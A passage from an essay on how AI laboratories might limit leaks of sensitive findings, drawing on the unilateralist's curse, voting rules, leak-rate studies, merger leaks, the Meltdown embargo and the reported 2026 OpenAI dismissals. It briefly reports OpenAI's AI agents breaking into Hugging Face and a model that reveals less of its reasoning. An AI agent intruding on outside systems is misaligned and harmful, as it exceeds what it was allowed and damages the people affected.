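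In theory, numbers can protect leakers even from an observer who sees everything. In *Information Theoretical Cryptogenography*, Jakobsen (2014) imagines that some Londoners know a password, which is the name of a museum, and that an all-seeing authority will punish anyone it is sure has revealed it. At an agreed time, those who know the password visit that museum. An ally notices that one museum is unusually busy, but the authority can't tell the informants from people who wanted to see the exhibits. Jakobsen proves more generally that members of a large enough group can reveal a secret between them while leaving reasonable doubt about whether any particular member leaked it. The proof concerns many people leaking together under a common scheme, which was not what the Dobbs investigators were looking for. The most similar danger for a laboratory is probably an outsider who collects a small,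 deniable hint from each of many employees.

### Colleagues who notice

Larger groups also contain more people who might stop a leak. A colleague may notice that a document has the wrong sharing settings, or talk an angry friend out of going to a journalist. Conjecture's rules give colleagues several ways to help prevent leaks. Existing members of a secret project can object before anyone new joins, and two named employees offered to listen to people who didn't want to take a worry to management. The policy also encourages staff to report their own slips quickly so that the company can close gaps in its rules.

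How much colleagues reduce the risk of a leak depends on how well they know each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of leaking, and that each close colleague independently has a 10% chance of noticing in time and preventing it. In a group of five who all work together, everyone has four close colleagues, so each person's effective *p* falls to 5% × 0.9^4, or 3.3%, and the group's risk falls from 22.6% to 15.4%. In a group of thirty, nobody works closely with all the others. If everyone still has four close colleagues, the group's risk falls from 79% to 63%, which is still about four times the small group's risk.

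The Dobbs inquiry offers little evidence that people in larger groups notice when a colleague might leak. The investigators looked for signs they associated with insider threats, including broken confidentiality rules, disgruntlement, stress and anger at the decision. The interviews produced very few leads, and hardly anyone would speculate about who was responsible. Those employees may have seen nothing, or they may have preferred not to accuse a colleague. The inquiry also couldn't count leaks that people had quietly talked their colleagues out of, because those leave nothing to investigate.

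Thousands of people kept some wartime secrets for years, so a large group isn't bound to leak. A researcher who is the only person to know a finding may have a higher *p* than any member of a group of three, because they have no colleague to catch a mistake and nobody to confide in without breaking the rule.

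## Deliberate disclosure when each holder can decide alone

Some holders disclose a finding because, after careful thought, they believe the world would be better off knowing. Once the team of four has told the outside specialist about its training method, five people can publish it. If four of them think the boost to AI capabilities outweighs the safety benefit and the fifth disagrees, the fifth can post the method online, and the others can't take it back.

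Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their hypothetical examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

### The most optimistic judgement decides

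The argument has four premises:

- Each of several people can act alone, whatever the others think.
- Each of them wants what is best for everyone.
- The action is equally good or bad whoever carries it out.
- Each person estimates its value independently, with some error, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

In this model, everyone is unselfish and unbiased. People overestimate the value of a release as often as they underestimate it, but only the highest estimate matters, because one person can release the finding alone. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

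Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of a release is −1, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. The formula is the same as the one for leaks, with the chance of misjudging the release in place of the per-person leak probability.

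Mistaken releases are most common when they do little harm. If the true value is only −0.1, at least one of five people will release the finding 95% of the time. At −2, the figure is 11%. These values are relative to the size of people's errors, so when people are more uncertain about a finding, one of them may release it even if it is more harmful. If Conjecture is right that people usually can't judge in advance whether a finding is worth releasing, the errors are large.

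### Talking, discounting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by just enough to remove the excess of bad releases. They describe three ways of doing this.

One option is for the five holders to share their evidence and reasoning, since they can see from the access list whom to consult. But well-informed people often still disagree, and the list leaves out anyone who has made the same discovery independently. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could cause an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, but he had no way to consult them all. He kept quiet until war broke out, then confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb.

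Holders can also discount their own judgement. A holder's decision to publish only makes a difference if nobody else would have published, so they should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else rates it lower than they do. In one version of the model, the best policy for a group of four is for each member to publish only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. This reduces the chance that someone publishes a finding when the true value of publishing is −1 from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, someone still publishes 94% of the time.

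*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes people for treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all agents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents could avoid the curse even without communicating. But they doubt that people can do the calculation, which requires estimating how many others could act and how wrong everyone is likely to be.

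The last way is to defer, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Holders keep their own opinions but leave the decision to someone else. Even letting the tallest person decide would work, because that person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low. More practical options are following existing laws and institutions, holding a majority vote, or, if the holders can't communicate, imagining how a vote would go.

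*Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that alignment researchers keep secret anything a colleague tells them and considers dangerous, even if they find the worry absurd, until the time when they would have learned it anyway. (An "exfohazard" is an infohazard that is harmless to the person who knows it.) If everyone complied, telling a colleague would add no risk that the colleague would release the finding on purpose. But one person's mistaken worry can silence everyone they have told.

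### A vote among five holders

Suppose that releasing the training method would be harmful, and that each of the five holders independently has a 10% chance (an illustrative figure) of wrongly favouring release. If each can act alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it (1 − 0.9^5). If release requires a majority vote, at least three must be wrong, which has a 0.9% chance.

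Now suppose that release would be right and each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If the group requires unanimity, any one objection blocks the release, which happens in 41% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The table shows both errors for every possible voting rule.

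| Votes needed to release | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a beneficial release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act alone) | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote makes sense if wrongful release and wrongful silence are equally bad. If wrongful release would do a hundred times as much damage, and findings that should be released are as common as those that shouldn't (two more illustrative assumptions), requiring four votes out of five minimizes the expected damage. Unanimity, which Conjecture uses for some of its decisions, suits a group that is even more afraid of release. A blocked release also does less lasting damage than a mistaken one, because the group can vote again later.

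Increasing the number of holders from five to nine raises the chance of a harmful release from 41% to 61% if each may act alone, but lowers it from 0.9% to 0.09% under majority vote.

This assumes that holders who lose the vote accept the result, though any of them could still publish. If one in five of those who wrongly favour release would ignore the vote (again an illustrative figure), a harmful finding with five holders gets out about 10% of the time. That is a quarter of the risk without a vote, but more than ten times the figure in the table.

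### When the holders make the same mistake

The five holders have read the same notes and probably trust the same tests, so their judgements are not fully independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a faulty test misleads all five, and that each has a 5.3% chance of going wrong when the test is sound. Each person's total chance of error is still 10%. If anyone may act alone, the chance of a harmful release falls from 41% with independent errors to 28%, because the errors now tend to coincide. Under majority vote, it rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Correlation therefore makes the curse milder and the vote less useful. If all five always agreed, both figures would be 10%.

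Discussion among the holders corrects mistakes when one of them knows something the others don't, but a persuasive colleague can also talk everyone into the same error. Having each holder write down a judgement before the discussion would preserve some of the independence that a vote relies on.

A vote can even make errors more likely. If every holder has a 60% chance of being wrong (an illustrative figure for a group with a shared bias), the majority is wrong 68% of the time. This is especially worrying when all the voters work for the same company.

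### When silence protects the organisation

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection of this kind themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with his security clearance presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them. More generally, Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission in arguing against them.

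They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to publish. They add that defiance may have done good in the past only because people were otherwise far too deferential, which may no longer be true in science, where originality wins prizes.

That last reply is less convincing for employees of AI companies, who can lose their jobs and their shares by speaking out. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' open letter calls for whistleblower protections* (2024) reported that the signers asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential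 information about risks "after other processes have failed". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already had to drop a policy that threatened to take back stock options from departing employees. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members.

The effect behind the unilateralist's curse helps the public when a company is hiding a danger, because only one employee has to report it. For illustration, if five people know and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting the danger, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If fear lowers each person's chance to 10%, also an illustrative figure, this falls to 41%. A policy that discourages every holder from acting alone therefore prevents useful warnings as well as bad releases.

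Sometimes one document is both a sensitive finding and evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, but the company tells regulators that it can't. Publishing the test would help attackers choose a target, but keeping it secret would leave the regulators misled. One way to reduce this conflict is to let any holder take such a finding to a small independent body, but require wider agreement before anyone publishes it. Publication needs the stricter rule because it can't be reversed, whereas a mistaken referral adds only a few holders. This works only if employees know which outsiders they may talk to and trust that they won't lose their jobs for it.

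### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July.

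The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation and came to suspect the three of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' internal designs. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked to see the three employees' personal phones and found that some of the employees had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear.

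OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a note of 9 October, which Financial Express published in full, the company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

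All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company and deny being the source for The Information. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak said in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that talking to METR was his job.

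Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed over access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake she told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI rejects.

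OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, what evidence it has, or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information was involved. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reports that the company did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies they had violated. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the commentator thezvi accepts that the company could have legal and ethical reasons for doing so, but he is sceptical because of its record. OpenAI dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaks in 2024, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

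Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the three leaked anything. This would be a case of the unilateralist's curse if someone had decided alone to show an outsider restricted material, but that hasn't been established, and the three deny sharing any.

In an open letter of 8 October, the researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak told the Journal he was hearing from colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. These reports come from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a count or a survey. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The dismissals could have this effect even if they were justified, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid, and their safest course is to avoid outsiders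 altogether. In the letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. A research leader at the company told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI said that assessors can ask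 to speak to other employees.

Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also limit what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to give a statement. The restrictions make an accidental leak less likely. They also prevent an employee who isn't on the approved list from discussing a concern about OpenAI itself in any depth with Apollo's assessors without OpenAI knowing.

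## What has been measured about leak rates

Conjecture had to guess how reliable its thirty employees were. In his 2016 study of conspiracies, Grimes tried to estimate a leak rate from real cases and arrived at about 4 leaks per million people per year. He wanted to show that large hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come to light by now, so he deliberately chose inputs that would underestimate how often people leak. His argument holds if large hoaxes would be exposed even at that low rate. A laboratory deciding whom to tell needs to err towards overestimating the per-person leak probability, *p*, because it will tell too many people if it underestimates *p*.

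### Three exposed secrets

Grimes assumed that exposures happen at random, at a rate set by *p* and the number of people involved. He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed.

The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's mass collection of internet data, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them even after doctors knew it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972. The third was a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory, where Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound tests before going public. A later review found that at least 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

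| Secret | People assumed to know | Assumed time to exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 years | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 years | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 years | 245 in a million |

Grimes based all of the headcounts on staff totals, not on the number of people who knew. For PRISM, he used the agency's entire staff. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, although only its venereal disease division ran the study. For the FBI, he used the modern forensic staff.

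He also had to assume how likely each exposure had been. He supposed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and calculated the lowest *p* that fits. For PRISM, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If the group's yearly rate of exposure is φ (the Greek letter phi), the secret survives six years with probability exp(−6φ).
2. Setting this to 0.5 gives φ = ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 per year.
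3. In his model, φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^30,000, so (1 − *p*)^30,000 is about 0.884.
4. Taking the 30,000th root gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million.

This is the lowest of the three estimates, and Grimes called it the best case, meaning the best case for the conspirators.

### His limits on group size

Grimes then calculated how many people could share a secret while keeping the chance of exposure over the whole period at or below 5%. The middle column of the next table gives his results for a group of constant size. The last column repeats the calculation with the FBI estimate and rounds the results to the nearest person.

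| Years the secret must last | Most people, at 4.09 in a million | Most people, at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 15 | 838 | 14 |
| 20 | 628 | 10 |
| 25 | 502 | 8 |
| 30 | 418 | 7 |
| 40 | 313 | 5 |
| 50 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

(Grimes's own table has 2,531 in the first row, but his text has 2,521, which is what his formula gives.)

A laboratory using the first column could tell more than a thousand people about a finding that must stay secret for ten years, but one using the second could tell only one team. Both columns come from the same study and differ only in which of the three secrets supplied *p*.

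### What the critics found

Readers began criticising the paper within days. The mathematical error that nmrqip reported concerned shrinking groups. Grimes had written that a one-off conspiracy of people with an average age of 40 would pass the 5% threshold at around 650 participants. He corrected the figure to 1,328 participants within ten years. He told nmrqip that the mistake had understated the risk and that his conclusions didn't depend on it.

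That reply didn't satisfy the science writer Martin Robbins, who argued in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017) that without the faulty parts the model is just a standard probability curve with improbable assumptions plugged in. In the comment thread, he added that nobody could derive a general value of *p* from three examples when one result was over 50 times larger than the other two. Richard Tol, another commenter, thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none, that Grimes had used the lowest, and that later work could add more.

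When Grimes studied conspiracy theories about COVID-19 in 2021, he converted the same best-case figure to a weekly rate, so that study isn't independent evidence for the figure.

Each of the three estimates rests on a single event, so they are even less certain than the 60-fold gap suggests. An exposure after six years could be an unlucky early leak from a very discreet group or an unusually late one from a leaky group. Suppose we rule out only the rates at which an exposure so early, or so late, would have had less than a 2.5% chance. For PRISM, with 30,000 people, *p* could then be anywhere between about 0.14 and 20 in a million. For the FBI, it could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 1,200 in a million. Because these ranges overlap, we can't conclude from these data even that the FBI's staff were leakier than the NSA's.

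These ranges also assume that the headcounts are correct, but they almost certainly aren't. Robbins pointed out that Grimes's PRISM figure includes everyone at the agency "from director down to janitor", when the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people instead of 30,000, Grimes's method gives a *p* of about 0.04% a year, a hundred times his estimate. If only the 28 hair analysts knew about the FBI's problems, *p* is 0.44% a year. At that rate, a secret known to thirty people has about a 12% chance of leaking within a year, compared with about one in 8,000 if *p* is 4 in a million.

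The durations are also debatable. Grimes counted the FBI case from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing his letters. He calculated that counting from 1932, when the laboratory was founded, would have cut the estimate to 21 in a million. He reasonably rejected the earlier date because early forensic scientists probably didn't know that their methods were faulty.

Tuskegee may not belong in the sample. Hagen notes that the researchers published their work in medical journals, and that the deception consisted of not telling the patients. Buxtun tried several times to draw attention to the study before he succeeded. A group of African-American professionals, including an employee of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about it to The New York Times and The Washington Post, but nothing happened. So the 25 years measure how long the public took to react, rather than how long the people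 involved kept quiet.

Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who says that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Snowden and Whitehurst, for example, discovered wrongdoing at their workplace and reported it. The objection matters for estimating how often conspirators confess, but much less for estimating leaks from a laboratory, where anyone who can open the material is a holder, whether or not they approve of its contents.

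### The secrets that nobody exposed

All three secrets in the sample came out. Researchers don't know about secrets that people are still keeping and can't include them, so leak rates estimated from such samples are too high.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Ten groups of 100 people each keep a secret. Three of the secrets leak after six years, and the other seven are still safe after twenty. A researcher who can see only the three leaks divides 3 by 1,800 person-years and gets a *p* of 0.17% a year. Including the seven silent groups raises the total to 15,800 person-years and lowers *p* to 0.019%, about a ninth as much. Silent groups have to be counted because their years without a leak are also evidence about *p*.

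Grimes acknowledged that using a sample of exposed conspiracies might make his estimates too high, but he thought his other choices more than offset this. He also thought *p* was probably much higher than his figure for most conspiracies, since even small ones such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate was also exposed, so using it as evidence has the same sampling problem. Hagen objects that nobody can calculate what fraction of conspiracies fail without knowing how many remain hidden.

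The inflated headcounts make the estimate of *p* too low, and the missing secrets make it too high. Either error could be a factor of ten or a hundred, and there is no way to tell from the data which is larger. The figure of 4 in a million is therefore not a reliable minimum for *p*, even though Grimes designed it as one.

The sample is also narrow. Robbins observes that all three cases come from large American institutions, two of them in law enforcement or security, where secrecy is part of the job. None involved a group of ten or twenty people, the size a safety team would usually be considering.

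### Leaked takeovers

Studies of company takeovers avoid part of the selection problem. Almost every bid for a listed company eventually becomes public, so researchers can count the bids that stayed secret until they were announced as well as those that leaked.

Intralinks, a company that sells secure document storage for mergers and acquisitions, has tracked deal leaks since 2009, for many years with Cass Business School in London. It infers a leak when the target company's share price moves unusually before the announcement. Intralinks (2020) classified 647 of 8,417 deals (7.7%) as leaked. According to SS&C Intralinks' *2024 M&A Deal Leaks Report* (2024), the rate was 8.3% in 2022 and 7.9% in 2023, against a long-run average of about 8%.

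Some of the deals counted as leaked probably stayed secret. The test flags price movements that would have only a 5% probability of occurring by chance, so it may wrongly flag 5% of the deals that stayed secret. If it does, and if it catches every real leak, a measured rate of 8% would correspond to a true rate of about 3%. But the test also misses some leaks, because a leak doesn't affect the share price if nobody trades on it.

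The rate is per deal, and turning it into a *p* requires knowing how many people knew about each deal. This series doesn't include that number, although it has a much better count of secrets than Grimes had. As an illustration, if the 8% is right and a typical deal has 10 insiders, each has a 0.83% chance of leaking it. With 200 insiders, the chance is 0.042%.

Leak rates also vary with place and time. Fortune (2015) reported that Hong Kong had the highest rate over the previous six years, at 18.6% of deals. Different rules on announcing takeovers make countries hard to compare, according to Cass Business School's *M&A Confidential* (2013), which cites the UK's financial regulator.

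In the United States, the leak rate fell from 12.6% in 2015 to 9.8% in 2016. Cass Business School's *Leaked information on M&A deals leads to higher valuations* suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission's record number of enforcement actions in 2016 may be the reason. But the commission charged fewer parties with insider trading that year, 78 compared with 87 the year before, which makes this explanation less convincing. Fear of punishment could still have played a part if people thought the risk had risen.

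Some insiders have a financial reason to leak. Fortune reported that the average takeover premium, the amount a buyer pays above the market price, was 51.2% for deals that leaked and 29.2% for those that didn't. A seller might therefore leak a bid to attract rival buyers. Desirable companies may also attract both higher bids and more gossip. After interviewing people in the business, the Cass researchers favoured a similar explanation, that the higher premiums were due to the quality of the targets.

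### More banks, more suspicious trading

Bankers have long believed that a deal becomes harder to keep quiet as more people join it. In 2007, the securities lawyer John Coffee told Bloomberg Markets that Wall Street could keep a secret among "under about 10 people". According to a quotation from 1981, the chance of a leak rises "geometrically" with each addition as directors, law firms, investment banks, public relations people and printers join a deal, each with a secretary. Under the simple formula, however, each new person of equal reliability adds slightly less risk than the one before.

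Both remarks appear in Acharya and Johnson's *More insiders, more insider trading* (2010), the most direct test of the belief. They studied 178 bids by private-equity firms for American public companies between 2000 and 2006, each worth more than $100 million, to see whether suspicious trading before a bid increased with the number of institutions financing it.

To measure how suspicious the trading was, the researchers estimated how each company's shares normally behaved from three months of daily data, then looked for unusually high returns or trading volume in the five trading days before the bid. In nine of the deals, the largest daily return was more than five standard deviations above normal. This happened only once in a comparison window three months before the bids. The researchers built similar measures for options, bonds and credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out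 if a borrower defaults.

The study measured the number of insiders by the number of equity investors named in each bid and the number of banks lending to the target company. Suspicious trading in shares and options increased with the number of equity investors, and suspicious trading in bonds and credit default swaps increased with the number of lenders. This is evidence that secrets are misused more when there are more insiders. It doesn't give a value for *p*, because the outcome is a score for unusual trading rather than a count of leaks.

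Deal size is an obvious alternative explanation. In the research summary *More Insiders, More Insider Trading*, Acharya and Johnson (2008) noted that larger deals had larger financing groups and more participants of other kinds. In the sample, the median market value was $1.6 billion for targets with more than seven lead banks and $230 million for those with fewer than four. Large companies also attract more journalists, analysts and speculators, any of whom might guess that a bid is coming.

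Deal size doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, though. If it were the only cause, the number of lenders should predict suspicious share trading about as well as the number of equity investors does. Instead, the number of equity investors was associated with suspicious trading in shares, and the number of lenders with suspicious trading in credit markets. The two counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.22. This suggests that the people who had the information leaked it. But the credit market evidence is thin, because only 34 targets had usable bond data and only 22 had credit default swaps.

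Acharya and Johnson found the same pattern among lenders in an earlier study, *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives*. They reported that signs of insider trading in credit default swaps increased with the number of banks that had lending relationships with a company, even when they controlled for trading unrelated to inside information.

Two features of these studies limit what a laboratory can learn from them. First, they count institutions rather than people, and a single bank may have two people working on a deal or fifty. The 2007 buyout of the energy company TXU involved seven investment banks and twelve law firms. Second, an insider can misuse a secret without telling anyone. A banker who illegally buys shares before a bid reveals the information to outsiders only through the trade's effect on the price.

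Acharya and Johnson also explain why more insiders need not mean more trading. If regulators investigate whenever total trading passes a fixed ceiling, a larger group has to share the same amount of safe profit, and each member may decide that trading isn't worth the risk. In their model, the best policy gets stricter as the number of insiders grows. They concluded that American enforcement had not become stricter as financing groups expanded. A laboratory could likewise keep closer records of who opens a finding as its access list gets longer. This would work for copying files, which leaves traces, but not for conversations.

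### Embargoes on software flaws

Computer security is a closer comparison to AI research, because the secret is technical and the people who know it are trying to prevent harm. When a flaw affects many products, the companies concerned often agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date so that each has time to prepare a fix.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns in its disclosure guidance that a flaw becomes harder to keep quiet as more parties learn of it. It bases this warning on experience with cases rather than on a measured leak rate per party. CERT/CC limits its own exposure mainly by limiting how long a flaw stays secret. By default, it publishes a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor.

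The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted much longer. These design flaws in most modern processors could let one program read another's data. Researchers at Google reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. In the meantime, they had to involve operating system developers and the large cloud providers, because the chip makers couldn't protect users on their own.

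The secret came out six days early, largely because of the repair work. Linux developers write their code in public, and outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a major change that would slow computers down and hadn't convincingly explained why. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that the company's chips didn't need the change, and his reason hinted at where the flaw was. The technology site The Register reported on the problem on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day.

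Part of the information leaked, and outsiders inferred the rest. Nobody had to betray the group, so an estimate of each person's trustworthiness would have missed the main danger. Adding developers increased the risk because outsiders could see their work. The same could happen to a safety finding if a laboratory suddenly changed its safeguards or hiring in a way that competitors could interpret.

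Independent discovery also limited how long Meltdown could stay secret. Three teams found it separately, so restricting how many people knew of the first team's finding couldn't have prevented the others from making it. A laboratory with a cheaper training method faces the same limit, because other laboratories may find the method themselves, and leak rates don't include such discoveries.

Judged by its outcome, the embargo mostly worked. It held for about seven months, nearly five times CERT/CC's default period, and many of the most important fixes were ready or almost ready when it ended. But there is no reliable count of the people who knew, so we can't use the embargo to estimate *p*.

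### Secrets kept by thousands

By early 1945, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War. The wider public did not learn that they had read Germany's Enigma messages until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, described it in a book.

Ignoring deaths, 9,000 people keeping quiet for 29 years after the war amounts to about 260,000 person-years. If Winterbotham's book counts as the only leak, *p* is about 4 in a million per year, the same as Grimes's best case. The match is a coincidence and shouldn't reassure anyone. Bletchley Park is famous because its staff kept quiet for so long, so choosing it creates the opposite selection problem to Grimes's. Most of the staff also knew only a small part of the work, so 9,000 overstates how many knew the full secret.

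More importantly, the secret had leaked long before 1974. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union. Germany didn't find out, which was what the codebreakers most needed, but the information reached a foreign government that Britain had chosen not to tell.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most didn't know what they were helping to build, because the project divided the work into compartments, which also hindered research. The American public learned of the bomb in August 1945, but the Soviet Union already knew, because at least three people at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, had given it information.

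The leak rate depends mostly on who is counted. Three spies among the Manhattan Project's 125,000 people over two years is a rate of 12 per million per year. If only 2,000 people at Los Alamos had technical knowledge worth stealing (an illustrative figure), the rate is 750 per million per year, or 0.075%. The second rate is more relevant to a research team because it excludes people, such as construction workers, who didn't know enough to leak the bomb's design.

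These leaks also took years to detect. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and Hall's role became public only in the 1990s. A security officer who reviewed the project in the summer of 1945 could have concluded that its most important technical secrets were safe. When the recipient wants to keep the theft quiet, an absence of known leaks is weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Using these rates for AI research

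Estimates of how often people leak differ enormously, partly because researchers mean different things by a leak. Participants in Salerno's study had revealed 26% of the secrets that someone close had confided to them. Grimes's rate is so low that, as Robbins pointed out, it can't describe ordinary gossip. The two figures are compatible, because telling a friend about an affair is far easier than proving publicly that a government agency has broken the law.

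A sensitive safety finding lies somewhere between the two. An attack on a model's safeguards is easier to leak than what Snowden revealed, because whoever receives it can try it. But the finding has to reach someone who can use it, and a researcher's partner usually can't. A merger insider can make money within days, whereas an AI researcher may want to warn the public, impress a colleague or be useful to a new employer. The takeover data don't measure how often people act on those motives.

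So none of these numbers can serve as *p* for an AI laboratory. The buyout studies do give some evidence that misuse of a secret increases with the number of institutions that share it, which is the direction the formula predicts.

A laboratory could collect better data about itself by recording how many people knew each finding and for how long, including findings that never leaked. But even a record with no leaks would prove little at first. Let *p* be the probability that a person who knows a finding leaks it within a year. If there are no leaks in *N* person-years, the highest reasonably plausible *p* is the value that would produce no leaks 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05 gives a *p* of approximately 3/*N*.

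For example, a laboratory where 100 people have each held sensitive findings for three years without a leak has 300 person-years of evidence. Its *p* could still be as high as 1% a year, and at that rate a group of thirty people would have a 78% chance of a leak over five years. To rule out a *p* above 0.1% a year, the laboratory would need about 3,000 person-years without a leak, and it would need to be confident that it would have noticed one.

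Until such records exist, testing a decision against several values of *p* makes more sense than looking for the right one. With thirty people who know the finding, the chance of a leak within a year is 3% if *p* is 0.1% and 79% if *p* is 5% (both values of *p* are illustrative). A team that would share the finding with those thirty people even at 5%, or refuse even at 0.1%, doesn't need a better estimate. If the team's decision changes somewhere between those values, it depends on a number that nobody has measured, and the team would do better to start with a shorter list, which it can extend later.

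## What extra contributors add, and how many to admit

If the team of four tells nobody else about its training method, it avoids the added risk of a leak but goes without the outside specialist's help. The calculations so far cover only the risk, so the team also has to estimate how much the specialist would contribute before deciding whether to tell them.

### What a colleague can contribute

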